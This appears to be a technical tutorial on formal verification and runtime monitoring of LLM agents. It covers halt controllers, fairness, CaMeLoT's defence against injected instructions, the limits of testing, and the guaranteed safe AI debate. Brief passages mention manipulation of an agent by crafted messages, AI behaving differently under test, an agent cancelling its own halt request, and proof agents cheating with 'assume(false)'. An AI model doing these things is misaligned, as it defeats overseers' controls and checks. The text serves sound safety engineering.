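The counterexample violates this assumption, because delivery is possible at every step from the alert onwards and never happens. Every other cycle through the Unanswered pairs violates it too, because a request is pending in both Alert and Waiting, and delivering it would lead to Halted. When the checker considers only fair traces, it finds no counterexample. Läufer and colleagues repair the microwave model in the same way, with weak fairness on the timer's tick.

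The result is a theorem:

> Every infinite trace of the four-state model that starts in Normal and satisfies weak fairness on delivery satisfies G(d → F h).

The proof is short enough to check by hand. After an alert, the model can only move between Alert and Waiting until it reaches Halted. If it never reached Halted, a request would be pending forever, but fairness would then force a delivery, which leads to Halted.

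The theorem gives no deadline. The sequence Normal, Alert, Waiting, Waiting already breaks G(d → F≤2 h), and a fair trace can begin with it if the delivery comes later. Fairness restricts only what happens in the long run, so it does not help prove safety properties, including the bounded halt rule. To prove a deadline, the engineer needs a timing assumption, such as that the channel delivers every request within two steps. This assumption is stronger, but a finite log can show that it is false, whereas no finite log can show that a pending request will never arrive.

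### Channels that can lose a request

The rules so far let the channel delay a request but not lose it. Suppose the channel can also lose a pending request, which takes the model from Alert or Waiting back to Normal. The trace Normal, Alert, Normal, Normal, … then violates the formula. Weak fairness does not exclude this trace, because after the loss no request remains to be delivered.

The controller therefore has to send the request again. It needs a fourth variable to record that an alert is still unanswered, since otherwise the state after a loss would be identical to the state before any alert. The model now has at most 16 states and one more rule, which lets the controller send a new request if the agent is running, an alert is unanswered and no request is pending.

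Retransmission alone does not make the formula true either. The channel might lose the first request, then the second, and so on forever. Delivery becomes possible again and again on such a trace but never stays possible, so weak fairness does not require it to happen. Strong fairness does, because it is the assumption

G F (delivery is possible) → G F (delivery happens).

With strong fairness on delivery and weak fairness on resending, the model satisfies G(d → F h) again. If the agent kept running after an alert, the controller would keep sending requests, so delivery would be possible infinitely often, and strong fairness would guarantee that a request arrives.

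Whether a real network meets this assumption depends on why it loses messages. If every copy has at least some fixed chance of arriving, independently of the others, the probability that none ever arrives is zero. But if somebody cuts the connection or blocks all halt requests, strong fairness is false and the theorem no longer applies.

### The language model as an unconstrained component

The controller's model allows for a language model, although none of its variables describes one. An alert may or may not arrive at any step while the agent is running, so the rules cover anything the LLM does, provided that it affects the three variables only by determining whether an alert arrives. *AgentVerify* (2026), a framework for checking agents against LTL formulas, calls this treating the LLM as a "non-deterministic oracle".

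Models of more complex agents list the LLM's options explicitly. *TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) checks how several LLM agents coordinate through messages and locks on shared resources. If an agent may either approve a document or ask for revisions, the model has a branch for each. TLC explores both branches in combination with every possible order of the other agents' steps, even if the LLM in use would nearly always approve.

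One proof covers every LLM, because a formula that holds when the agent may do anything in the modelled vocabulary also holds when a particular LLM does only some of those things. The theorem about the controller still applies if the shop switches to a newer LLM, or if a customer manipulates the current one with a cleverly worded message. This requires the modeller to avoid fairness assumptions about the LLM itself. In the example, the fairness assumptions concern only the channel and the controller.

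However, the proof can't rely on the LLM's good behavior. As the first section explained, an unconstrained model of the refund agent violates G ¬v no matter how careful the real LLM is. The model also contains no probabilities, so an action the LLM takes once in a million runs counts the same as one it takes in every run.

The theorem also does not cover an agent that can take steps missing from the four-state model. For example, if the refund agent gains access to the controller's settings, it might be able to cancel a pending halt request, and the model has no such step.

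The argument that one proof covers every LLM also depends on the kind of formula. An LTL formula holds for a model if it holds on every trace, so it still holds when a particular LLM produces only some of those traces. But a CTL formula stating that something is possible can hold for the model and be false for a particular LLM. For example, a model in which the LLM may do anything has a trace in which the agent asks staff for approval, but a particular LLM may never ask.

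*Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) presents a tool that builds the model from the LLM's actual choices. The tool describes a state to the LLM in a prompt, extracts the chosen action from the reply, and adds the states to which that action can lead. It repeats this for each new state and passes the finished model to Storm, a probabilistic model checker. The model contains only states that this LLM can reach, so the checker raises no false alarms about actions the LLM would never choose. However, the LLM must decide from the current state alone, and the tool fixes the random seeds so that the same prompt always gets the same answer. A proof therefore applies to one LLM with one prompt format and one choice of seeds.

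### State explosion and bounded checking

Searching the combined system for cycles takes time roughly proportional to its size, which grows very fast, a problem known as state explosion. Each additional two-valued variable doubles the number of possible states, so 3 variables give 8 states and 30 give more than a billion. When components run side by side, their state counts multiply, so ten independent copies of the four-state controller have 4¹⁰ combined states, or about a million.

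The benchmark of Xia and colleagues gives examples of model sizes for LLM agents. In three groups of tasks, the agents coordinate only through locks. For two of these groups, the model has 525 states with three agents and three locks and 2.1 million with seven of each, growing roughly eightfold each time one agent and one lock are added. For the third, it grows from 336 states to about 867,000. The number of states is less predictable for tasks with message channels, because the number of possible message orders also grows rapidly. Across all 48 tasks, the models had between 30 and 7.7 million states, and TLC checked each of them in under a minute.

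The largest model describes seven agents writing a survey paper. TLC first found a trace in which one agent finished while another was still working on revisions, which left three more agents stuck. An LLM used the trace to repair the protocol, and after two repairs TLC found no violation. Of the 48 protocols, 30 passed on the first attempt and none needed more than four repairs. Xia and colleagues check only safety properties, such as the absence of deadlocks, so the proofs do not establish that the agents ever complete their work.

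A channel that can hold any number of messages would make the model infinite, so Xia and colleagues limit the length of each queue. TLC checks this limit as an invariant. A protocol that can exceed it fails the check, which is safer than silently ignoring the longer queues.

"Bounded" checking can mean limiting queues, agents or other quantities and exploring every state within those limits. In the narrower sense, bounded model checking looks for counterexamples of at most k steps, usually by translating the question into a large propositional formula for a solver. If the solver finds none, a longer counterexample may still exist. In the controller's model without fairness, a search limited to one step would find no error, because the counterexample needs an alert followed by a loop in which the request is never delivered.

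Modellers can also reduce the number of states by leaving out detail. A model that recorded refund amounts to the cent would have a million values for amounts up to $10,000, but the refund rule depends only on whether the amount is above $500. *AgentVerify* points out that if the description is too coarse, the modeller can no longer express the safety property.

### Published checks of agent systems

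*Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (Sharma, 2026) proposes a way to enforce changing policies on AI agents, with drug dosage as the main example. The system compiles the policy into a grammar and prevents the LLM from generating any token the grammar excludes. Sharma's TLA+ model has variables for the current policy, the proposed action, the network, the decision and the position in the grammar. It contains one agent and three possible actions: a safe dosage, an unsafe dosage and a case to escalate to a human. Policy versions go up to five.

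TLC generated 1,738 states, of which 324 were distinct, and found no violation. The main property, an invariant, requires the system to deny every action the current policy makes invalid. A second property requires every policy update to take effect eventually. Sharma assumes that network interruptions eventually end. Without such an assumption, an update could wait forever, like the halt request in the Waiting state.

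The check covers every state this configuration can reach, but Sharma acknowledges that it omits several agents acting at once, realistic conflicts between policy updates and unlimited sequences of policy versions. Sharma argues that the small model is still informative, citing the small-scope hypothesis that most design errors already appear in small configurations. That hypothesis is a generalisation from experience, and the proof does not depend on it or support it. The model also takes the labels "safe" and "unsafe" as given, so the proof does not show that the grammar excludes every harmful dose. Sharma notes that the grammar would not block a dose within the permitted range that is harmful because of an interaction with another drug.

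Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, check an agent's plan before the agent carries it out. Their system extends CaMeL, a defence developed at Google DeepMind against malicious instructions hidden in the data an agent reads. In CaMeL, one LLM sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short Python program, while a second LLM without access to tools reads the untrusted data. Since the plan is complete before the first tool call, the checker does not have to allow for everything the LLM might do next. The check works as follows:

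1. CaMeLoT divides the program into tool calls, assignments, conditionals and loops.
2. It translates them into a finite-state machine. The machine may take either branch of a conditional and repeat a loop any number of times.
3. It labels the states with the tools called and with whether their inputs come from trusted sources.
4. The model checker nuXmv checks the machine against the policies.
5. If a policy fails, the planning LLM receives the counterexample and revises the plan.

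In one example, the plan reads messages from a channel, uses the second LLM to find Bob's email address in them, and sends a message to that address. The model has five states. The check fails because the address comes from untrusted text, and the policy allows messages only to trusted recipients. Nikolaou and colleagues do not report the size of their other models.

They write the policies in CTL but say that a linear logic would have been enough for their examples. One policy, a response property like the halt rule, requires the agent to eventually resolve or escalate every incident ticket it opens. They tested seven policies from computer security on seven plans, each written by hand to break one of the policies. CaMeLoT caught all seven violations, while a simplified version of CaMeL, which examines each tool call separately, caught one. The team expected this because they had chosen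 policies that CaMeL cannot express.

A comparison on AgentDojo, an existing benchmark for tool-using agents, is more informative about ordinary use. CaMeLoT could fully reproduce 22 of CaMeL's 28 security policies before execution. The other six depend on facts known only during the run. On 22 of the 97 benchmark tasks, both systems allowed plans that did not do what the user wanted. They agreed on whether to allow or block the plan in 59 of the remaining 75 tasks.

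Treating loops as open-ended can cause false alarms. If a plan resolves a ticket only after a loop, the model includes a trace that repeats the loop forever and never resolves the ticket. The ticket policy would fail unless the modeller assumed that the loop ends. The safe plan in the security experiment has no loops, so that experiment does not test this case.

CaMeLoT can also extract requirements from the user's request. An LLM selects from ten templates, such as "a requires eventual b", and ordinary code turns its selection into a formula. The LLM identified exactly the required actions in 85 of the 97 AgentDojo tasks. When LLMs wrote the CTL directly, the share of formulas with valid syntax and known names ranged from 182 of 655 for GPT-4.1 nano to 493 of 494 for Claude Haiku 4.5. A valid formula may still have the wrong meaning, as with the translations in the previous section.

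The evaluation in *AgentVerify*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, checks recorded runs, although the paper's full title includes "LTL Model Checking". The framework describes an agent as a finite-state machine, with roughly 120 states in the experiments, and provides 23 formula templates. A model checker could search all of such a machine's traces for a counterexample. In the experiments, however, GPT-4-turbo worked through 15 synthetic scenarios, and the tool then checked the recorded traces. It combined each trace with an automaton for the negated formula, much as a model checker would, but each trace is a single path, so a passing result applies only to that run.

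This analysis has a published accuracy of 86.67% in detecting violations. A proof about a model has no accuracy rate, because the formula either holds for every trace or fails for at least one. Checking a finite trace against a formula is also exact, so the missed violations probably come from formulas or propositions that did not capture what went wrong. A simpler method that checked conditions before and after each action reached 80%, and the difference was not statistically significant. The framework's runtime monitor reached only 6.67%, which the preprint attributes to violations that spanned more steps than the monitor's time limits allowed. Dantas and colleagues rate 12 of the 38 studies they assessed, including AgentVerify, at high risk of bias.

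## What a proof covers and what a set of tests covers

A model checker and a tester may both report that a rule φ holds, but their reports make different claims. The model checker's claim is

every trace σ of the model M satisfies φ,

and the tester's claim is

each of the n recorded runs r₁, …, rₙ of the real system satisfied φ.

The proof covers every trace of a model, while the tests cover only n runs of the real system, so neither result implies the other. If the halt rule has no deadline, no finite test can show that the system violated it, because the system could still halt later. The comparisons below therefore mostly use rules that a finite run can violate.

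### Sampling sequences and visiting states

If the agent chooses among 20 types of tool call and a session consists of ten calls, there are 20¹⁰, or about 10¹³, possible sequences. A test rig running a thousand sessions per second would need about 325 years to try each sequence once, even if it ignored differences in amounts, orders and messages. A suite of 3,000 tests covers at most one sequence in 3.4 billion.

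A model checker can cover many sequences at once by tracking the states they lead to. Suppose three yes-or-no facts determine what can happen next: whether there is an unused approval, whether an alert is unanswered, and whether the agent is halted. The model then has at most 8 states and, if each call has a single outcome, at most 8 × 20 = 160 transitions. Two sequences that lead to the same state have the same possible futures, so the checker examines those futures only once. By checking at most 160 transitions, it covers all 10¹³ sequences of ten calls and all longer sequences.

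This saving depends on choosing the right three facts. If the real payment tool starts to misbehave after its thousandth call, two histories that the model treats as the same lead to different behavior. A long test might reveal this difference, but the proof can't, because the model leaves it out.

### What 3,000 passing tests establish

Let p be the probability that a run breaks the rule. If the runs are independent, all n of them pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

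(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. With 3,000 failure-free tests, the bound is about 0.1% per run.

| Failure-free tests | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures per day at that rate, with a million runs a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

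In the second row, 3,000 clean tests are too few to rule out 1,000 failures a day, though the true rate may be zero. A single failure among the 3,000 would raise the bound to about 0.16%.

This calculation does not depend on the number of possible sequences, which is 10¹³ here. To bound how often the agent fails, a tester needs a representative sample of what the agent will encounter. This makes the method usable for language models.

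*Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) gives such a bound for a runtime monitor that watches a pedestrian detector in a driving simulator. The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios, and the paper puts the upper limit on its false-alarm rate at 3.6%. The formula above gives 3.0% because it places the whole 5% chance of error on the upper side, while the paper's two-sided interval places only 2.5% there. Under either bound, the monitor could still raise a false alarm in about one of every 30 ordinary scenarios.

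The bound holds only for inputs like those in the sample. In the ordinary scenarios, the pedestrian detector met its safety requirement with 99% reliability. If that means one failed run in 100, the same method gives an upper bound of about 4.7% on the failure rate. Yang and Wang then ran 100 scenarios with rain, fog, glare and partly hidden pedestrians, and the detector failed in 31 of them. The refund agent could face a similar shift when a product recall brings thousands of unusual complaints, or when the LLM's provider changes the model.

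An adversary causes a worse problem because he chooses the inputs. Suppose one in a billion messages from ordinary customers would get the agent to pay $900 without approval. A suite of 3,000 random tests would almost certainly miss it, and at a million sessions a day the shop would expect one such failure about every three years. But someone who discovers the message can send it a hundred times an hour. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, make this a main argument against relying on tests, since attackers may be better than testers at finding dangerous inputs. They add that an AI system might recognise a test and behave differently during it.

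The tests also have to be independent. If an LLM writes 3,000 customer messages from thirty templates, the suite may contain little more information than thirty messages would. If engineers fix the agent after a failure and rerun the same suite, a clean result doesn't support the bound, because they have fitted the agent to those tests.

### Why full coverage is not a guarantee

Test coverage measures how much of a system a set of tests has run. Line coverage counts lines of code, branch coverage counts the outcomes of conditions, and state coverage counts the states of a model. Low coverage is a useful warning that parts of the system are untested, but high coverage is only limited evidence that the system is correct, because running a line once does not test it with every value or after every possible sequence of earlier events.

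Suppose the payment tool refuses a refund if the amount exceeds $500 and there is no approval on file. Three tests are enough to run every line and produce every outcome of both conditions: a $60 refund, a $900 refund without approval, and a $900 refund with approval. All three would miss a bug that lets an approval for order 17 also unlock order 23. The tool never compares the approval's order number with the refund's, and coverage doesn't detect the missing comparison because it measures only existing code.

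State coverage has the same weakness. The four-state controller from the previous section has nine transitions, and these three runs use all of them:

- Normal, Normal, Alert, Halted, Halted
- Normal, Alert, Waiting, Halted
- Normal, Alert, Alert, Waiting, Waiting, Alert, Halted

In each test run, the agent halts within five steps of every alert, so no test violates G(d → F≤5 h), even though the suite covers every state and transition. But the model also permits an alert followed by five steps of Waiting, which violates the formula, and a model checker would return that trace as a counterexample.

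Code coverage is nearly meaningless for the language model itself. Much the same inference code runs for every message, so one harmless question about delivery times covers almost all of it. Differences in behaviour come from the model's weights and the input text.

### Errors that tests can find and a proof cannot

A proof covers the model, the formula and the assumptions that the engineer supplied. If one of them is wrong, the proof is still valid, and running the real system is often the easiest way to discover the error.

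The model of the system used in a proof may be wrong. Suppose the payment tool retries a payment after a timeout, but the model allows only one payment per call. The engineer can prove that no approval leads to two payments, even though a test on a slow network will produce two.

A proof may rely on a wrong assumption, for example that the channel delivers every halt request within two steps. A tester can unplug the network for a minute to see whether the controller has any other way to stop the agent.

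The formula may also be wrong. Yang and Wang's monitor caught 29 of the detector's 31 failures. In the other two runs, the detector confidently classified a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, and the formula only required consistent, confident detection of pedestrians. Proving that the monitor implemented the formula correctly would not have revealed this omission. Yang and Wang propose another rule, that the system must never classify a real pedestrian as a statue. This works in a simulator, which records what each object is, but a car on the road has no such record.

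A test can expose a wrong formula only if somebody judges the result by a standard other than the formula. A test that uses the formula as its oracle repeats the formula's error.

### Bugs in software that comes with a proof

Even when the model and the formula are right, the program may differ from the model. Researchers have looked for such differences by testing software that has machine-checked proofs. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues used a tool called Csmith to generate random C programs, then compiled them with several compilers and compared the results. They reported more than 325 bugs. One of the compilers was CompCert, whose developers had proved that its main stages preserve the meaning of a program. Csmith found errors in parts of CompCert that the proof did not cover, such as the front end that reads the source code. About six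 CPU-years of testing on the early 2011 version found no wrongly compiled programs.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, reviewed and tested three verified systems for coordinating groups of servers. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong answers. The bugs came from false assumptions, mostly at the boundary between verified and unverified code, and the team found no errors in the protocols. The proofs were worthwhile, and they also indicated where to test. For the refund system, that would be the code connecting the controller to the payment tool, the network and the disk.

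### Comparing a running system with its specification

McCann (2026), in *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance*, uses both proof and testing on Mashin, a system for AI workflows. Mashin checks a workflow's permissions before the workflow can make a web request, run a command or cause any other outside effect. McCann specified the permission logic in Rocq, a program that checks proofs, and proved theorems about the specification. He then rewrote the specification as a 148-line reference program and compared its decisions with those of the running system on randomly generated inputs. He tested seven properties on 10,000 inputs each.

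On the 188th input, the specification allowed a command that the running system refused. One part of the system asked for a permission named "compute.exec", but the list of permissions contained only "compute.code.execute". The unit tests had missed the mismatch because they test each part separately, and each part worked by itself. The bug made the system too strict, so it threatened usefulness, not safety. After McCann fixed it, the tests found no more disagreements. By the rule of three, 10,000 inputs without a disagreement put the disagreement rate for one property below about 0.03% for inputs from this generator.

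McCann describes this as the standard of evidence behind seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, but in discussing related work he calls such testing an intermediate step towards seL4's full verification. His accounts of what he tested also differ. He describes comparing the reference program with the production system, but lists as a limitation that the tests did not cover the production system directly. A companion paper, McCann's *Effect-Transparent Governance for AI Workflow Architectures* (2026), states that the theorems are not end-to-end guarantees about compiled programs.

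The central safety property is also weaker than it sounds. McCann summarises it as permitting outside effects only under governance authorisation. In the formal definition, a permission flag starts as false, becomes true at the first check and never becomes false again. It becomes true whatever the answer to the check is. If "io" means an outside effect and "check" a permission check, the property is roughly

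¬io W check,

or "no outside effect before the first check". A program that made one check, received a refusal and then did as it liked would satisfy it. Mashin is built to check every request, and another of McCann's theorems excludes effects after a refusal, so the design is probably better than the property. Still, Rocq can confirm only that the proof establishes the property as written. The development contains 454 machine-checked theorems, and their number is no evidence that the main one expresses what its author meant.

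### Proofs about production code

In *The Unfireable Safety Kernel*, Dobrin and Chmiel (2026) verify code that actually runs. Their kernel is a separate program that authorises or refuses an AI agent's actions. A component called a circuit breaker blocks requests after repeated failures to reach the kernel, then lets one through as a trial after a waiting period. Dobrin and Chmiel use the model checker Kani to verify the function that decides whether a request may go ahead. The function takes the breaker's state (closed, open or half-open) and two yes-or-no values, so it has 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 possible inputs. Kani covers all twelve, and so does an ordinary test that they also supply, because a test can cover as much as a proof when there are few enough inputs to try them all.

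The production code calls the verified function itself, so there is no separate model that could become outdated. But the proof takes as given the two yes-or-no values that other code computes from a clock and a lock. The proof also doesn't establish whether the kernel authorises the right actions.

For the wider design, Dobrin and Chmiel use Z3, an automatic solver, to prove that in a model, if the gate approves a request under a fail-closed configuration, then the kernel allowed the request and no transmission error occurred. Fail-closed means that any fault counts as a refusal. To guard against a vacuous proof, they also check that a fail-open configuration is possible, which shows that the fail-closed condition excludes something. Ruling out vacuity would also require showing that the gate can approve a request under a fail-closed configuration. They report further non-vacuity proofs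 for individual gates but do not give the formulas.

The kernel's translation from Python to Rust shows what proofs and samples can miss. The two versions produced identical output on 1,000 generated requests, apart from four fields, such as timestamps, that had to differ. After deployment, a daily job replayed 570 requests against the live system and found nine differences that a sampled check on each code change had missed. These included different decisions and different treatment of malformed requests.

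Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues (2026) point out in *TLA-Verus* that TLA+ cannot detect drift between a specification and a program. They translate TLA+ specifications into Verus, a verifier for Rust programs in which specification, proof and code can share one language. An engineer could then write a refinement proof, which shows that the specification permits everything the code does. *TLA-Verus* leaves those proofs for future work, so its results so far concern specifications and not programs.

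The researchers began with 16,459 pairs of a specification and a property. A conventional translator turned 5,160 of these into usable proof tasks, and LLM agents found machine-checked proofs for 3,094, or 60%. An LLM translator produced 12,352 usable tasks, and the agents proved 492 of the 500 they tried. The two success rates are not comparable, because the researchers drew the 500 from tasks the agents had already proved in the conventional translation.

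Many properties never became tasks because the agents judged 2,851 unprovable in the LLM's translation, and another 1,235 were trivial or vacuous. Strelbytska and colleagues explain that some of the unprovable properties are false, but more depend on assumptions kept outside the specification, for example in a settings file for TLC. An agent may also cheat by adding the line "assume(false)", which lets a proof establish anything, so scripts reject any proof that contains it.

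### Bounded, probabilistic and statistical checking

Some methods offer less than a full proof but cover more than a set of tests. Bounded model checking with a limit of ten calls could cover all 10¹³ sequences in the earlier example, but it would not cover the eleventh call.

Probabilistic model checking adds probabilities to the transitions and calculates how likely a formula is to hold. Suppose that at each step the channel delivers a pending halt request with probability 0.9, loses it with probability 0.02 and otherwise keeps it pending. Let x be the probability that the request ever arrives. Then

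x = 0.9 + 0.08x, so x = 0.9/0.92 ≈ 0.978,

which fails a 99% requirement. If the controller replaces a lost request at once, the equation becomes x = 0.9 + 0.1x and x is 1. The probability that a request arrives within five steps is then 1 − 0.1⁵, or 99.999%. For a larger model, the checker solves one such equation for each state.

An engineer can assign probabilities only to the channel and leave the LLM's choices open. The checker then finds the lowest probability of a timely halt over every way the LLM might choose, so the proof still covers any LLM. If the engineer instead estimated the LLM's behaviour from logs, the result would depend on every condition that applies to the test bound, including the one about adversaries.

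The answer depends heavily on the assumed delivery probability. If the true probability is 0.8 instead of 0.9, missed deadlines are 32 times as frequent. If the network fails in long outages, five consecutive attempts may fall within the same outage, and the calculation no longer applies.

Statistical model checking is for probabilistic models too large to solve. It simulates random runs and counts how many satisfy the formula. By Hoeffding's inequality, an estimate within ε of the true probability, with a chance of error of at most δ, needs

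n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

independent runs. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05 this is 18,445, however many states the model has. For ε = 0.001 it is about 1.8 million, so the method is expensive for rare failures. It has the sampling error of a test and also the modelling error of a proof, but simulated runs are cheap and harm nobody.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want guarantees of this kind for advanced AI systems. Their proposal, guaranteed safe AI, has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The system's outputs reach the world only after verification.

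The halting controller's world model has four states, but one for a machine that synthesises DNA, an example used in the debate, would have to cover a good deal of biology. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, compares requiring such a model to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Other sceptics object that predicting a virus's effects would require simulating a whole body at the molecular level, with complete data about the body's initial condition.

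Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, answers these objections in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). The world model, she argues, doesn't have to be exact. It has to be a sound overapproximation, which means that everything the real system can do is among the things the model allows:

Traces(real system) ⊆ Traces(M).

If the traces of M include every behavior of the real system, a formula that holds on every trace of M also holds for the real system. A model that only limits a temperature to below 50 degrees can be accurate without predicting the temperature. The refund model leaves the LLM unconstrained in the same way. Both models can raise false alarms because they allow behavior that may never occur in the real system.

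Ammann applies this to viruses. One would check each protein of the virus against each protein on the surface of human cells, rather than simulate a whole body, and certify the virus as unable to infect people if no pair permits entry. She accepts that this is beyond current capabilities and would exclude some useful gene therapies. It would also miss some harmful things, since a DNA sequence can encode a toxin without belonging to any virus. No proof can establish the inclusion itself, because the real system is not a mathematical object, so the evidence for it has to come from science and testing.

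Steve Omohundro, another co-author, gives a different answer in the comments on Ammann's post. He writes that a biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and the proof would show that the machine synthesises nothing else. He says nobody proposed to determine automatically which sequences are safe. Proving that a machine keeps to a list is much closer to existing verification, but it relies on the board to judge which sequences are safe.

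The two sides also use the word "guarantee" differently. Some critics take it to mean a failure rate of zero. Agustin Martinez Suñe replies that the specification may contain probabilities, so that the guarantee is a limit on risk. Ammann likewise argues that complete certainty and mere estimates are not the only options. She recommends a runtime monitor that compares observations with the world model and hands control to a simpler backup system when they diverge. A critic who had attended the workshop behind the original paper responds in the comments that such monitoring would be pointless if there were a guarantee. This objection applies only to an unconditional guarantee. A proof relative to a model does not show that the model is accurate, and a monitor can look for signs that it is wrong.

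He also calls the proposal "vaporware" because it has not been demonstrated. Another commenter thinks this is unfair less than a year after the paper, but agrees that there is no compelling demonstration yet. Ammann's own example, a table-tennis robot trained in simulation, illustrates the difficulty. The simulation's model of the soft rubber bat is good enough for the robot to beat most human players, but there is no certified limit on the model's error. The example shows that simple models can be useful, which few critics deny.

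Ammann describes a way to reduce what the verifier has to show by using two controllers: an advanced AI system and a simple one that engineers trust. The verifier only has to show that, over the next two steps or so, the simple controller could still bring the system back to safety. If it can't show this, the simple controller takes over. The refund system's halt is a crude backup of this kind, although it cannot recover $900 that the agent has already paid.

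Ammann limits the proposal to areas with a solid scientific basis, such as electrical grids and supply chains, and does not consider it promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally. Hatfield-Dodds and Ammann both see value in verified software. Hatfield-Dodds denies that it can replace other work on AI safety, while Ammann thinks that securing critical software alone would matter a great deal.

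The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds the programme behind the largest planned demonstration of the idea, but the programme has since changed direction. It originally aimed to show that frontier AI can deliver economic value in safety-critical areas under mathematical guarantees, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* thesis. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) reports that general-purpose AI had advanced faster than expected, so the programme would stop investing in specialised AI systems and expand its modelling and verification tools instead. ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that was to award £18 million for machine-learning work, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page. Dalrymple says his conviction is unchanged, but the demonstration that sceptics asked for now depends on other people using the tools.

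## Checking the formula while the system is still running

An LTL formula is true or false of an infinite trace, but a runtime monitor has read only the part up to the present. After step 3 in the refund agent example, the monitor has recorded the $900 refund and the alert. Whether the trace satisfies the halt rule depends on whether the controller halts the agent at the next step, next week or never.

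A model checker handles infinite traces by looking for loops. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2011), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, explain that a monitor cannot do this because an observed state usually contains only a few variables of interest. When the same state appears twice in a log, the system may have changed in ways the log does not record, so two Waiting steps in a row do not prove that the agent will wait forever.

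### Three verdicts

Bauer and colleagues therefore allow a monitor three verdicts. For a finite trace u and a formula φ, the verdict is

- "satisfied" if every infinite continuation of u satisfies φ,
- "violated" if no infinite continuation of u satisfies φ, and
- "undecided" otherwise.

A verdict of "satisfied" or "violated" is final, because further steps can only rule out continuations and never add any. It also comes as early as possible, at the first step after which the outcome no longer depends on the future. On the refund agent's trace, the verdicts are:

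| Formula | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F p | undecided | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |
| G ¬v | undecided | undecided | violated | violated | violated |
| ¬h U d | undecided | undecided | undecided | satisfied | satisfied |
| G(v → F h) | undecided | undecided | undecided | undecided | undecided |

A monitor with only two verdicts would have to give F p and G ¬v the same verdict after step 1, since the trace has violated neither. But the refund has permanently satisfied F p, while G ¬v can still be violated, as happens in step 2.

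The verdict on a compound formula does not follow from the verdicts on its parts. Before the first step, F h and F ¬h are both undecided, yet F h ∨ F ¬h is already satisfied, because at every step the agent is either halted or not. F p ∨ F d also has two undecided parts, but is itself undecided. A monitor must therefore track more than a verdict for each part.

### Rewriting the formula after each event

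One method, called progression, replaces the formula after each step by whatever the rest of the trace still has to satisfy. Write φ⁺ for what remains of φ after one step. The rules follow the meaning of the operators:

- q⁺ is "true" if the proposition q is true at this step, and "false" if not.
- (¬φ)⁺ = ¬φ⁺ and (φ ∧ ψ)⁺ = φ⁺ ∧ ψ⁺.
- (X φ)⁺ = φ.
- (φ U ψ)⁺ = ψ⁺ ∨ (φ⁺ ∧ (φ U ψ)).

It follows that (F φ)⁺ = φ⁺ ∨ F φ and (G φ)⁺ = φ⁺ ∧ G φ. "Eventually φ" remains until φ comes true, while "always φ" remains permanently, along with any part of φ that the current step leaves unresolved.

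Let R stand for the halt rule, G(v → F h). At step 0, v is false, so v → F h is true and only R remains. At step 2, v is true and h is false, so v → F h becomes true → (false ∨ F h), which simplifies to F h. The whole trace gives:

| Step | True propositions | Remaining formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | R |
| 1 | p | R |
| 2 | p, v | F h ∧ R |
| 3 | d | F h ∧ R |
| 4 | h | R |
| 5 | h | R |

The extra F h at steps 2 and 3 means that the agent's violation still requires a halt. If the agent committed another violation at step 3, progression would produce a second F h, but F h ∧ F h is equivalent to F h, so one halt can satisfy the requirement created by several violations.

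The verdict is "satisfied" when every trace satisfies the remaining formula and "violated" when none does. Amjad and colleagues prove that these verdicts agree exactly with the three-valued definition, and they checked the proof in the proof assistant Isabelle. The agreement requires a simplifier that recognises every formula that all traces satisfy and every formula that none do, which is hard. Suppose the shop adds a rule that nobody may halt the agent once the holiday sale has begun. If the sale begins between a violation and its halt, the halt rule leaves F h and the new rule leaves G ¬h. No trace satisfies both, so the correct verdict on the two rules together is "violated". A simplifier that examines F h and G ¬h separately does not detect the conflict, so it reports a violation only if a halt comes.

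A complete test converts the remaining formula and its negation into Büchi automata and searches each for an accepting loop, but Amjad and colleagues describe it as slow. A tool can use faster simplifications instead, but some verdicts then come late or never. Simplifying also keeps the formula short enough for most practical uses, although the formula still grows exponentially in some contrived cases.

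### Compiling the formula into an automaton

The other common method does most of the work before the system starts. In outline, the construction of Bauer and colleagues is:

1. Build one Büchi automaton for φ and another for ¬φ.
2. In each, mark the states from which the automaton can still accept some infinite trace.
3. For each finite trace, work out which states each automaton could have reached. If the automaton for φ can be in no marked state, the verdict is "violated". If the automaton for ¬φ can be in none, the verdict is "satisfied".
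4. Combine the results into one deterministic machine and merge the states that lead to the same verdicts.

The result is the smallest deterministic machine that gives the right verdicts, and it needs only one table lookup per event. In the worst case, its size is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Bauer and colleagues tried the construction on a well-known collection of specification patterns, and nearly all the monitors had fewer than 100 states and transitions combined.

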